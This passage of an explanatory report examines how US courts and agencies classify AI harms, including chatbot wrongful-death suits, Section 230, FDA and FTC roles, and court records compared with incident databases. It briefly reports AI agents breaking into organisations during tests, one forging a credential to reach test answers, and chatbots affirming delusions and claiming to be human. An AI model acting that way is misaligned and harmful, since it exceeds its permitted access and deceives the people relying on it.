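Google's break-ins came from the same kind of test, run by the same outside firm, Irregular, which says it had told all the developers concerned by late July. Google confirmed the incidents about seven weeks after Anthropic had published about its own, and after the *Wall Street Journal* had learned of them. The law was equally uncertain for both companies, and each decided for itself when the public, and any agency relying on the news, would find out.

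## How have courts and agencies classified chatbots that harm their users?

When a chatbot harms its user, the only evidence may be a long private conversation that the family finds afterwards, if at all, whereas a break-in by an AI agent usually leaves a trace in the developer's logs. Megan Garcia's fourteen-year-old son died by suicide in February 2024, after ten months of using Character.AI, an app whose chatbots play characters. She sued the app's maker on 22 October 2024 (Law360, *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc. et al*). Her lawyers call it the first wrongful death suit of this kind against an AI company in the United States. No American law then dealt specifically with companion chatbots, so both sides had to argue about what a chatbot resembled.

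### What each classification changes

| If a chatbot is | It resembles | Legal effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A product | A car or a power saw | The maker is liable for a defective design or a missing warning, often without proof of carelessness |
| A speaker | A book or a film | The First Amendment, which protects free speech, may bar the claim |
| A publisher of others' words | A web forum | Section 230, a 1996 statute, bars claims over what other people wrote |
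| A medical device | A heart monitor | The maker may need approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before selling it |
| A professional | A therapist | Practising without a licence is illegal |

The product, device and professional categories put duties on the company, while the speaker and publisher categories protect it. Device approval and licensing also apply before anyone is hurt, because an official must first give permission. The other categories matter only once somebody sues, and most of the legal argument so far has been about them.

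The two protective categories are hard to combine, because if a chatbot's replies are the company's own speech, they are not somebody else's words. Goldman notes in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that the defendants in Garcia's case relied on the users' right to receive the words, so they did not have to say who had written them.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

The defendants in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025) were Character Technologies, its two founders and Google, which had supplied the company's computing and later licensed its model. They asked the court to dismiss the case. At that stage a judge assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true and decides whether they would amount to a valid claim. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida let most of the claims proceed.

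The company raised a free speech defence, and FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, a case summary by an American free speech group, notes that the First Amendment has defeated similar claims against other media for decades. Conway accepted that the company could assert its users' right to receive the chatbots' words, much as the Supreme Court once let a beer seller challenge a law on behalf of the young men it could not serve. But at that stage she was "not prepared" to hold that the words were speech.

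The company compared its chatbots to video game characters and to people on social media. Conway objected that the question was *how* the chatbots resembled protected media, not whether they did. The Supreme Court protected video games because they communicate ideas through characters, dialogue and plot, so the company had to explain why a language model's output communicates ideas in the relevant sense. Sunstein and Brewer likewise require that the resemblance in any analogy matter to the reason behind the rule.

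Goldman, a law professor, thinks words strung together are obviously speech, and that a court could reasonably ask only who is speaking. His criticism of Conway's wording is fair, but it is hard to say who is speaking. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (Hilbert, 2026) describes a proposed test called speech certainty, under which words are someone's speech only if that person knew what they were saying when they said it. An engineer who trains a model does not know what it will tell any particular user. But a reader's right to receive words may not depend on whether anyone chose them, and Conway had already accepted that listeners have such a right.

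The second dispute was whether the app was a product or a service. The rule Florida follows gives only tangible examples of products, such as a car, a water heater and a chair, and courts generally refuse to treat ideas or words as products. But a Florida trial court had held that the ride-hailing app Lyft was a product, in a suit by a man who said the app had distracted the driver who hit him. His complaint was about the app's design, not the information in it.

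Conway drew the same line, treating Character.AI as a product where Garcia's claims concerned defects in the app but not where they concerned ideas or expressions within it. The alleged defects included the lack of age checks, the lack of any way to report problems or block indecent content, and the chatbots' human mannerisms, such as stuttering, pretending to type and insisting that they were real people. Conway reasoned that the app's design made the conversations possible, even if the conversations themselves did the harm.

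Goldman calls this distinction illusory because nobody can describe the defects without describing what the app says. He is right about the mannerisms, because a chatbot's stutter is part of its wording. He is less persuasive about age checks, which a company can add without changing the conversations. The product category therefore fits the features that chatbots share with other apps better than it fits their conversation, which sets them apart. Goldman also argued that the First Amendment forbids compulsory age checks online, but a month after Conway's order the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring them on pornographic sites.

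Conway also held that the company had a duty to take precautions because, by releasing the app, it had created a foreseeable risk that it could control. Conway allowed Garcia to argue that the company should have warned parents and that it had deceived users with characters that claimed to be real. Google could be liable as a component supplier, but Conway dismissed the claim that the defendants had intentionally inflicted emotional distress.

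None of this became settled law, as no appeals court reviewed the reasoning and no jury heard the evidence. Conway refused to allow an immediate appeal in July 2025, according to lecture slides from George Mason University (2026). The families and the companies settled through mediation, as was announced in January 2026, and Character.AI filed for bankruptcy that October. KFBK News Radio's *Character.AI Files For Bankruptcy, Disney To Buy Assets For $20 Million* (2026) connects the two events. Harrison Dupré's *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (2026) cites weak revenue as well as the suits over minors' deaths.

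### The suits against OpenAI

In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a sixteen-year-old Californian who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI. According to Semafor, they allege in their complaint that the company launched its GPT-4o model with features "intentionally designed to foster psychological dependency". Seven more suits followed in November, according to *November 2025 Tech Litigation Roundup* (Batt and Dinçer, 2025). Four concerned deaths, and three came from people who said ChatGPT had damaged their mental health.

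The plaintiffs' lawyers wrote their claims to fit the product category. In their memorandum, filed in the Superior Court of California's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), they blame design choices: a memory that stores intimate details, a humanlike manner, a tendency to agree with users and an insistence on continuing the conversation. These claims follow the line Conway drew because they concern how the chatbot works more than what it said. In September, Garcia (2025) similarly described the memory feature to a Senate committee as capturing "a psychiatric profile of our kids."

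OpenAI argued in the Raine suit that the boy had broken its terms of use, which forbid using ChatGPT for self-harm, and that Section 230 barred the claims, according to Techyes. But unlike a forum, which passes on what its members write, ChatGPT composes its replies. Plaintiffs in a suit over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University make this argument, saying OpenAI is not "a passive repository for information", according to Best Law Firms' *AI Companies Face Mounting Claims Over Real-World Harm*. OpenAI could answer that a model's text derives from what other people wrote, but the model still generates the wording.

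Recent decisions about social media also weaken the publisher defence. Hilbert describes a California case, *K.G.M. v. Meta*, in which the judge held that Section 230 covers decisions about what to publish but not decisions about how to design an app. The jury later found that Meta and Google had acted with "malice, oppression, or fraud".

The rulings of 2026 in the OpenAI cases mostly concerned procedure:

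- On 3 February a California judge combined twelve suits and paused them until a new judge took over. The order expressly stopped any argument over whether the claims were legally valid. OpenAI had supported combining the cases, and the Raine family had opposed it.
- On 13 April a federal judge, Richard Seeborg, refused to dismiss or pause a suit over a man who killed his mother and then himself. According to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*, the man's estate says ChatGPT confirmed his delusion that she was spying on him, and the mother's estate is suing separately in state court. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) explains that Seeborg did not think the state case would resolve every claim.
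- The same month Judge Harold Kahn ordered OpenAI to keep one user's account locked and to hand over his chat logs. His former girlfriend said he was dangerous and would use ChatGPT to plan threats, as Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* reports.
- In August Judge Ethan Schulman approved the lawyers who will lead the combined cases for the plaintiffs, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026).

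Kahn's order did the most for the person who requested it, and he could issue it without deciding whether ChatGPT was a product, a speaker or anything else. The order was easier to grant because OpenAI had suspended the account the day before she sued.

The combined cases, which decide the most, have moved slowest, and their number was still growing a year after the November suits. In July, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (Swift, 2026) reported that lawyers expected about two dozen cases to become 50 or more. In October, Tech Justice Law (2026), one of the firms involved, announced three more, including one over the death of a fifteen-year-old.

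OpenAI uses the same range of defences when the victims are strangers. It told a Florida court that it could not have known what the university gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. The widow of one victim argues in response that the First Amendment does not protect the company's conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

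### What the evidence on causation can show

OpenAI's main answer to the Raine family is that ChatGPT did not cause the death. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that, in its filing, OpenAI said the boy had told the chatbot about suicidal thoughts that began several years before he used it, and that the chatbot directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

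Suicide usually has several causes, so earlier risk factors don't rule out a contribution from the chatbot. Its referrals to helplines don't rule one out either, since a chatbot can recommend a helpline in one reply and do harm in another. When the family sued, OpenAI conceded that its safeguards work best in short exchanges and that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" in long ones. The chat logs show what the chatbot said and when, which is a better record than courts have in most such cases, but they cannot show what the person would have done without it.

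Figures for all users have a different weakness, because they include people who were already ill. Hilbert cites OpenAI's estimate that 0.07 per cent of people who use ChatGPT in a given week show signs of psychosis or mania, and calculates that this is about 630,000 people. But the World Health Organization estimates that schizophrenia alone affects roughly 0.4 per cent of adults, about six times OpenAI's figure, so OpenAI's estimate would not be surprising even if ChatGPT had made nobody ill. To show an effect, researchers would have to compare users with similar people who do not use chatbots, or follow the same people over time.

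The estimate is much better evidence of what the company could foresee, because a firm that knows hundreds of thousands of its users may be in crisis each week cannot easily claim it had no reason to plan for them.

The legal question is also narrower than whether chatbots cause suicide. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) defines harm by comparing a user's life with what it would have been without the chatbot and with a more responsibly designed one. A product case can rest on the second comparison, because a design may be defective if a reasonable alternative would have avoided the injury. A plaintiff could therefore win even if chatbots help most of their users. The paper presents most of its causal claims as hypotheses to test. In their memorandum, the plaintiffs make the much stronger claim that chatbots "can cause psychosis in unsuspecting users",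 which no court has yet tested at trial.

### The medical and professional categories

The FDA decides whether software is a medical device largely by its intended use, which it judges mainly from how the maker describes and sells the software. A chatbot sold to treat depression is therefore a device, but one sold as a companion or a general assistant usually isn't, even if many people use it for the same purpose. On 6 November 2025 the FDA, which had not yet authorised any mental health device that uses generative AI, asked its outside advisers on digital health how it should assess such devices.

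Under this test, a predictable chatbot can face stricter requirements than an unpredictable one, because the category depends on the seller's wording, as it did for credit default swaps. Woebot, a therapy chatbot that mostly gave replies its staff had written in advance, closed in June 2025. Its founder told the health news site STAT that the cost and difficulty of meeting the FDA's requirements were largely to blame. Companies that made no medical claims could offer far less predictable chatbots without applying to the FDA.

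Licensing law could classify a chatbot by what it does instead of how a company advertises it. Garcia's complaint listed characters labelled "Psychologist" and "Therapist", which the app allegedly recommended often. Conway treated these labels as possible deception, though she noted that Garcia never said her son believed the therapist characters were licensed. In August 2025 Illinois prohibited companies from offering therapy by AI, with fines of up to $10,000. In a suit filed in October 2026, the parents of a woman with epilepsy say that ChatGPT was in effect practising medicine without a licence when it advised her on her treatment, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. If a court agreed, a general chatbot could fall into the professional category whatever its maker called it.

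### The order of events

| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| February 2023 | Italy's data protection authority blocks Replika, a companion app, citing risks to children and emotionally fragile people |
| March 2023 | A Belgian newspaper reports the first widely known death, of a man who had confided in a chatbot for weeks |
| 28 February 2024 | Garcia's son dies |
| 22 October 2024 | Garcia sues |
| December 2024 | Texas opens the first state inquiry into Character.AI |
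| January 2025 | The FTC refers a complaint about Snapchat's chatbot to the Justice Department |
| May 2025 | Conway rules in Garcia, and New York enacts the first American law on AI companions |
| 11 September 2025 | The FTC orders seven companies to answer questions about companion chatbots |
| 13 October 2025 | California's governor signs a companion chatbot law |
| January 2026 | Kentucky sues Character.AI |
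| 14 October 2026 | Eight states sue OpenAI |

The FTC ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how they test their chatbots for harm to children, limit children's use and make money from users' attention. It issued the orders under its power to study an industry, which does not involve accusing anyone of breaking the law.

New York's law, in force since November 2025, requires companion apps to have a procedure for detecting suicidal thoughts and directing users to help. The apps must also remind users at least every three hours that they are not talking to a person. California's law, in force since January 2026, adds protections for children and lets injured people sue for at least $1,000 per violation. From July 2027, it also requires companies to report each year how often they directed users to crisis services. It covers any chatbot "capable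 of meeting a user's social needs", with exceptions such as customer service bots. Because this definition depends on what the chatbot can do rather than how its maker sells it, it avoids the weakness in the FDA's test.

The state lawsuits rely on older law. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the eight states coordinated their cases, share counsel and make many of the same accusations that states had recently settled with Meta. Attorneys general who had spent years working on social media quickly saw what chatbots had in common with it, much as Schauer and Spellman's account of expertise would predict. The comparison with social media fits children's heavy use of an app better than it fits a chatbot confirming an adult's delusions.

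### Did the law adapt, or did agencies wait for deaths?

Conway ruled less than fifteen months after the death and seven months after Garcia sued, using existing categories. That was fast compared with the manufacturers' cases that Levi traced over decades. AI Laws' *What the Megan Garcia case tells us about AI Liability* reads the decision as a sign that existing law is flexible enough to handle harm from AI without new doctrines. Companies also changed their products while they faced lawsuits and inquiries. In October 2025, Character.AI said it would stop letting under-18s hold open-ended conversations with its chatbots.

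The case for adapting existing law is weaker than it looks because it rests mainly on one preliminary ruling in a case that settled. That ruling also depended on a bereaved mother bringing the suit. Fraser, in *Using existing legal frameworks to ensure AI accountability*, is hopeful about negligence law but says that in an ideal world individuals would not have to bear the "terrible cost and stress" of suing. He also thinks the danger was foreseeable, because computer scientists have known since the 1960s that people become attached to even crude chatbots.

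American agencies acted only after the first death led to a lawsuit. At first they did not know about the deaths. Hilbert notes that no system tracks harm from AI, and that the people closest to a user may not recognise it. According to Garcia's complaint, her son's therapist did not know about the app and blamed social media. A Colorado family later linked a thirteen-year-old girl's death in November 2023 to Character.AI, but did not sue until September 2025.

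Something other than ignorance explains why nobody examined the apps before October 2024, and what happened afterward. The FDA misclassified chatbots that people used for therapy, because its test put them in the same class as ordinary software. The FTC's part was mainly a failure to use power it already had. Its ban on unfair practices covers conduct that is likely to injure people, so the commission did not need to prove that a chatbot had caused any particular death. Anyone who opened the app could see characters that claimed to be therapists. In January 2025 the commission thought it had enough evidence about Snapchat's chatbot to refer a complaint to the Justice Department, but Andrew Ferguson, who became chairman days later, had objected on constitutional grounds. The department had not filed a case by the time the FTC sent its September orders.

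The FTC had reasonable grounds not to sue. The evidence on causation was thin, the free speech question was open, and a lost case could have made later ones harder. But none of this was a reason to put off asking questions, because the FTC can send information orders without suspecting a violation. It could have sent them in February 2023, when Italy's regulator acted on the risk to children without waiting for a death.

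## Which AI harms reach court, and which do not?

The chatbot suits began when a family found the conversations and a lawyer thought an old legal category might cover them. Many AI harms never lead to a suit. In *Visible to the Court*, Yu and Hutson (2026) compared the AI disputes that American federal judges have written about with the AI failures recorded in a public database. Their results suggest that what reaches court depends more on which harms existing statutes recognise than on where AI does harm.

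### What federal judges have written about

The study covers opinions, the written decisions in which judges explain their rulings. A search of a government archive for "artificial intelligence" and "machine learning", last run on 25 April 2026, produced 727 opinions that used "artificial intelligence" in their first ten pages. One author read them all and removed 168 in which AI was not central, leaving 559. The team developed a list of topics by coding small batches together, then had GPT-5, an OpenAI language model, code the rest. They checked its work on 50 opinions by hand and found agreement on the topic of 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

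| Topic | Opinions | Published share | Share without opinions on AI as a litigation tool | Example of an allegation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Intellectual property | 135 | 28.79% | 39.5% | Anthropic trained a model on song lyrics without permission |
| AI as a litigation tool | 217 | 27.08% | – | A party filed a document that AI had written |
| Consumer protection | 86 | 18.34% | 25.1% | A company misled investors about its AI |
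| Data protection | 43 | 9.17% | 12.6% | A dating app scanned users' faces without consent |
| Harmful conduct | 38 | 8.10% | 11.1% | Uber's software rated a ride as a high risk for sexual assault, and Uber did nothing |
| Discrimination | 22 | 4.69% | 6.4% | A property company hid housing adverts from older Facebook users |
| Competition | 18 | 3.84% | 5.3% | Meta used AI to extend its hold on social media |

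The published shares are calculated from 469 "relevant cases", although the topic counts add up to 559. Opinions about AI as a litigation tool mostly concern people filing text written by a chatbot, so they provide little evidence of harm outside the courtroom. Corporations were the defendants in 77 per cent of the remaining 342 opinions, and disputes over who owns AI technology or the material used to train it were the largest group.

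### The comparison with reported incidents

The AI Incident Database is a public collection of AI failures and harms, which its editors compile mainly from news reports submitted by the public. Yu and Hutson used a March 2026 copy, and one person matched its incident types to the topics in the opinions. The percentages imply a total of about 988 incidents.

| Type of incident | Incidents | Share | Nearest topic in the opinions |
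| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| System safety failures and limitations | 261 | 26.42% | No clear counterpart |
| Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | 193 | 19.53% | Spread over several topics |
| Discrimination and unequal performance | 147 | 14.88% | Discrimination, 4.69% |
| Disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale | 84 | 8.50% | No clear counterpart |
| Privacy and security | 76 | 7.69% | Data protection, 9.17%, but defined differently |
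| Devaluation of human work and culture | 2 | 0.20% | Intellectual property, 28.79% |

System failures make up a quarter of all incidents and have no counterpart among the legal categories, but their victims may still have legal claims. The database sorts incidents by what went wrong, whereas courts sort disputes by what the plaintiff may claim. Someone injured by a faulty AI system sues for negligence, so the opinion appears under harmful conduct. In one such case, two people sued the Norfolk Southern railway for relying on AI to monitor its track.

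The gap is more serious for disinformation, because no general American law lets people sue for being misled by a false story about public affairs.

The difference on discrimination arises partly because copyright and patent disputes make up much of the court records but hardly appear in the database, which shrinks every other topic's share of the opinions. Without those disputes and the litigation opinions, discrimination accounts for 22 of 207 opinions, or about 11 per cent. That is still below 14.88 per cent, but not by a factor of three.

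Yu and Hutson attribute the difference partly to the need to prove intent to discriminate, which is hard when an opaque program made the decision. Constitutional claims do require this proof, but federal employment law also allows claims against practices that have unequal effects without a good business reason, so intent cannot be the whole explanation. Yu and Hutson also argue that such harms are scattered and vary from person to person, which makes it harder for victims to sue as a group. This reason is more convincing, especially since a rejected applicant may never learn that software made the decision.

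### How far to trust the comparison

The search missed opinions that use only the term "algorithm" or "automated decision system". It also left out state courts, where most of the suits against OpenAI over users' deaths are pending. There is no opinion to find when a case settles before a judge writes one, or when an agency issues an order without going to court. A single long patent dispute can produce several opinions. The database also includes incidents outside the United States.

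Incident counts have weaknesses too. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, point out that a raw count mixes how readily people report a harm, how many people use the system, and how often each use causes harm. A rise in the count doesn't show which of these increased. When they searched the database for chatbots that had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it, they found two incidents in 2024 and twelve in 2025. The 2024 incidents were individual suicides, but the 2025 incidents represented between 10,014 and 110,025 conversations because a few entries summarised reports about many users.

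News coverage also favours certain harms. According to *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), databases built on it over-represent large companies in the English-speaking world. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, notes that a child's growing dependence on a chatbot rarely produces a single reportable event. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) makes a similar point about technical failures in which nobody dies. Both kinds of harm are probably scarce in both the database and the court records, so comparing those sources cannot reveal them.

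News reports offer another way to estimate how many incidents reach the law. Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, used a language model to classify the responses reported in 1,127 records from the same database. In 253 of them (22 per cent), the report mentioned a lawsuit, a prosecution or some other action by courts or police. The researchers warn that journalists report lawsuits more readily than engineering fixes, which inflates the figure. But they used only the first article linked to each incident, which lowers the figure because suits are often filed later.

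*RealHarm* (Le Jeune, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a narrower study done for a company that tests AI, gives a lower number. It reviewed publicly reported failures of chatbots and similar systems and classified each by the most serious harm it did to the business running the system. That harm was legal liability in just over 10 per cent of cases and damage to reputation in almost 90 per cent. On either estimate, most reported failures do not lead to legal action that makes the news.

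### What this says about agencies

A harm that never reaches court may still reach an agency. Government bodies brought the case in only 21 of the 342 opinions and were defendants in 24, but agencies do much of their work without a judge. For example, the FTC's orders to seven chatbot companies do not appear in these records.

Yu and Hutson's comparison shows that people have the power to bring AI disputes to federal court mainly where an older law happens to give them a claim. It doesn't show what any agency knew, and it can't include harms that stayed secret, because an incident enters the database only after someone makes it public.

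Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026), in *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, examined 480 incidents from the database and found that outsiders had brought 456 of them to light. Companies' own monitoring had detected the other 24. This fits the view that companies seldom find or admit their own failures, but Mumtaz et al. caution that a failure a company finds and fixes quietly probably never enters the database. They also count regulators as outsiders, along with journalists, users, researchers and litigants, so the figures can't show how often a regulator was the first to bring an incident to light.

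### Harms that fitted without trouble

Some AI harms have fitted existing law easily. In *FTC v. Click Profit*, a court found that a business had made false or unsubstantiated claims about using AI to pick profitable products for online shops. The FTC could apply the ordinary ban on deceptive claims without having to settle what AI is, because a false claim about software misleads buyers just as a false claim about a vitamin does.

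In *Mobley v. Workday*, the plaintiff alleges that the hiring system Workday supplies to many employers is biased against applicants over 40. Age discrimination law concerns how employers treat applicants, so it can apply whether a manager or a program sorts them. The less familiar question is whether the supplier is responsible as well as the employer.

Disputes over AI training have also reached court as copyright cases. Nobody in these cases doubts that copyright is the right category, but judges disagree about the results. ROSS Intelligence trained a legal search tool on case summaries from Westlaw, a rival service. In September 2026 a federal appeals court ruled that this was not fair use, the exception that permits some copying, according to the Rio Times's *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026). The court distinguished the tool from generative AI. In June 2025 two California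 judges had ruled for AI companies on fair use, one in *Kadrey v. Meta*, a suit by authors over books used to train a language model.

An existing law can cover even a new kind of political deception. After a caller used a clone of Joe Biden's voice to mislead voters in New Hampshire, the League of Women Voters sued under a statute on automated telephone calls. The statute would not have applied if the same recording had spread on social media, though voters could have been just as misled.

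### The argument that existing law is enough

*Holding AI Accountable* (Lior, 2024) argues that tort law, the part of civil law that compensates people for injuries, has adapted to factories, cars and the internet and can adapt to AI. Like the critics of OpenAI's hacking test, Lior relies on the rule that only the general type of harm has to be foreseeable. She argues that developers should be liable for the results when AI systems pursue unintended goals, because they release these systems knowing that this sometimes happens.

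Lior also thinks that courts can hold the people who control an AI agent liable for its acts, as they hold employers liable for the acts of their staff. An employer can escape liability when an employee is on private business, but in her view this defence never applies to software, which has no private business. Her position on foreseeability is persuasive. Her comparison with employers is weaker, because an employer's liability normally depends on the employee having done something wrong, and courts have no settled way to decide whether software was careless or intended harm.

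Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, relies on negligence instead. He regards it as the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers today, because it covers any activity that creates a foreseeable risk of injury. Unlike product law, it can also cover a model that escapes from an internal test, is stolen because its developer guarded it badly, or is given away by its developer.

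A negligence standard also suits a technology whose benefits go largely to people other than its maker. Under strict liability, a developer pays for all the harm its model causes but cannot charge for all the benefits, so it may hold back a useful model. A court deciding whether a developer was careless can take those benefits into account.

Negligence serves as tort law's catch-all category, but unlike "investment contract" or "unfair practice", it has no agency to license, inspect or collect reports.

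Ramakrishnan defends negligence only with qualifications. Negligence law mainly protects bodies and property, and imposes a duty to avoid purely financial or emotional harm only in narrow circumstances. If a developer's carelessness led its AI sales agent to defraud a customer, or its chatbot to draw a child into sexual conversation, neither victim could recover in negligence under current law. He sees a similar problem with AI agents that hack, and thinks judges would have to borrow from the hacking statute to create a duty that negligence law lacks.

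He proposes that developers have a duty to take care not to release an AI agent that does what would be a crime or a deliberate wrong if a person did it. This would avoid the problem of intent that troubled prosecutors after the attack on Hugging Face. A court would ask only whether the developer had been careless, and would use the criminal law to decide what the developer should have prevented.

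Carelessness is also hard to prove, since many of the experts who understand the most capable models have worked for the companies that build them. Ramakrishnan would let a jury infer carelessness from an AI system's behaviour alone, for instance if a chatbot urged a user to commit suicide. Courts have long allowed a similar inference when a barrel falls out of a warehouse window onto a passer-by.

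Judges have yet to adopt either proposal, so even this careful version of the argument shows only that existing law could become sufficient. Judges also couldn't solve every problem. A company can't pay for a catastrophe that costs more than it owns, so the threat of damages does little to prevent one. A developer facing a ruinous claim might even take greater risks in the hope of earning enough to survive. In 2024 Ramakrishnan, a leading defender of negligence law, argued in the *Wall Street Journal* that tort law was the best way to regulate AI and that direct regulation might be premature. By 2026 he had changed his mind because dangerous capabilities were emerging, and he now wants the law to require developers to investigate risks under independent supervision. His shift makes it hard to argue that lawsuits alone are enough.

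### What a lawsuit needs

A lawsuit generally needs an injured person, a provable cause and a defendant whom a court can order to pay. Yu and Hutson explain that risk alone does not normally support a negligence claim, so a near miss gives nobody grounds to sue, however much it reveals about the next accident. The need for an injured person also excludes harms spread thinly over many people. For example, a false story may affect an election even though no single voter can show a loss.

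Lawmakers can relax this requirement. Illinois lets people sue over the careless or secret collection of their facial measurements and sets fixed damages. Yu and Hutson found that plaintiffs often challenge the collection of data, or a company's public claims, because the law is clearer on those points than on what an AI system later does to people. How a statute is written therefore affects which part of an AI system judges examine.

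The requirement to prove causation is harder to relax. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) concludes that some uncertainty about an incident's cause and extent is unavoidable. A database editor can record that uncertainty, but a plaintiff must prove causation despite it. Lior suggests borrowing from cases about DES, a drug given to pregnant women that harmed some of their daughters years later. The daughters couldn't tell whose pills their mothers had taken, so a California court let them recover damages from the manufacturers in proportion to each one's market share. This approach might help a victim who knows that AI caused the injury but not whose AI it was. But courts have rarely extended it beyond DES, because it assumes that the products are interchangeable. It also wouldn't help someone who can't show that AI caused the injury.

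Some cases end before a court examines what caused the harm. Many customer contracts require disputes to go to private arbitration. In *Force v. Facebook*, relatives of people killed or injured in terrorist attacks argued that Facebook's recommendation software had helped to spread the attackers' material. An appeals court held that Section 230, the publishers' protection that OpenAI has also invoked, barred the claims, so it did not have to decide whether the software had contributed to the attacks.

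An AI harm may not reach court if the defendant is abroad or unknown. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, describes an Australian mayor who considered suing OpenAI after ChatGPT falsely linked him to a foreign bribery scandal. He did not sue, but the case would have raised questions about which country's courts should hear it and which country's law should apply. Tran adds that when a local firm builds a medical chatbot on a foreign company's freely available model, the local firm's liability may be fairly clear but the foreign company's is unsettled.

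Victims of fake images and recordings often have no one to sue, because they can't find out who made the fakes or with which tool. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, analysed 962 incidents in the database and found that having an identifiable developer and user did not bring more accountability. Many incidents in which a large technology company had both built and run the system drew little or no formal response. The strongest demands for new laws came after incidents with no known developer or user, most of them involving deepfakes.

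## Which AI risks are existing categories likely to miss?

Somebody has already noticed most of the harms described so far. Predicting which AI harms agencies will miss next requires arguing by analogy from these cases, and an analogy can rest on similarities that don't matter. Finance has the longest history of such cases, so it makes sense to check first how well it fits AI.

### Is finance a good source case?

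Lawyers wrote credit default swaps partly to keep them out of insurance law, whereas an AI agent that forges a credential to get at test answers isn't trying to stay outside a statute. Some lessons from finance therefore don't carry over to AI. One is that judges should look past the paperwork to the economic substance, as the Supreme Court did in the orange grove case. That helps against clever drafting, which AI failures don't involve.

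Companies' choices affect how the law treats a failure. A company that sells a chatbot as a companion rather than a treatment stays outside the Food and Drug Administration's rules on medical devices. If a company keeps a model for its own use, it is unclear whether European officials can order a recall.

Every swap also had a buyer, who kept a copy of the contract and could demand collateral, but two of the three organisations that Anthropic's models entered had not noticed. In 2008 nobody had a full list of who had promised what. The written evidence is often better for AI because a developer's logs can record each step an agent took, though one company usually holds those logs.

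Victims of AI failures have more reason to complain than parties to a swap did. Buyers and sellers of swaps both wanted to avoid insurance law, so neither reported the other. Hugging Face had made no such agreement, and it announced within a week that it had been broken into.

The lesson about missing elements carries over to AI best, because it doesn't depend on anybody's intentions. The statute on stolen vehicles didn't cover aeroplanes, though nobody had designed them to escape it. The lesson about how officials find out also carries over. The futures regulator learned of index participations early through an approval process, but swaps had no such process.

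### Five warning signs

The earlier cases suggest five signs that an agency will miss a harm:

- A required element is absent although the danger is present. Swaps lacked proof of loss, and the 2026 break-ins lacked a person who intended them.
- No agency wants the thing. Two agencies fought over index participations, but the Consumer Product Safety Commission showed little interest in scooters.
- The threshold describes past disasters. New York set bond insurers' reserves for bonds that default one at a time, and the state AI laws count deaths and injuries.
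- The harm is spread thin, so no victim has much reason to complain.
- Only the maker can see it.

In the table below, 1 means a sign was clearly present, ½ partly present and 0 absent. Misses include cases where officials had the power to act but did not use it.

| Case | Element absent | No agency wants it | Threshold from past disasters | Harm spread thin | Only the maker sees | Total | Missed? |
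| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mortgage options, 1981 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |
| Index participations, 1989 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |
| Failed crypto ventures | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | Partly |
| Bond insurers' swaps | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | ½ | 1½ | Yes |
| AIG's credit default swaps | 1 | ½ | 0 | 0 | ½ | 2 | Yes |
| Sports contracts | 0 | ½ | 0 | 1 | ½ | 2 | Disputed |
| Electric scooters | ½ | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2½ | Yes |
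| Hugging Face break-in | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | ½ | 2½ | Yes |
| Break-ins found in developers' records | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 | Yes, though Australia heard 12 days before the public |
| Chatbots and suicide | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | Yes |

The totals are higher for the misses, but that is weak evidence because the signs come from these same cases. There are also only ten cases, and most are included because something went wrong. Only two are clear successes, and both involved products that needed approval before anyone could trade them, which alone might explain why officials saw them in time. Some scores are also debatable. For example, the swaps cell has a half because the CFTC wanted to look into swaps in 1998 before Congress stopped it.

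Thinly spread harm is the least supported sign that existing categories will miss a risk. It is clearly present in only two cases, and officials knew about both products. The support may be weak because such harms seldom become cases, as the comparison of court opinions with incident reports suggested.

With those limits in mind, we can apply the signs to five risks. Some have already caused small-scale harm, and others are mostly conjecture. They also show that lists of harms can be incomplete. For instance, Curl and Rozenshtein's six headings have no obvious place for failures that arise between systems.

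### Prices that rise without an agreement

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against price-fixing, has forbidden agreements in restraint of trade since 1890. Competitors break this law automatically if they agree on prices, but not if they arrive at the same high price separately.

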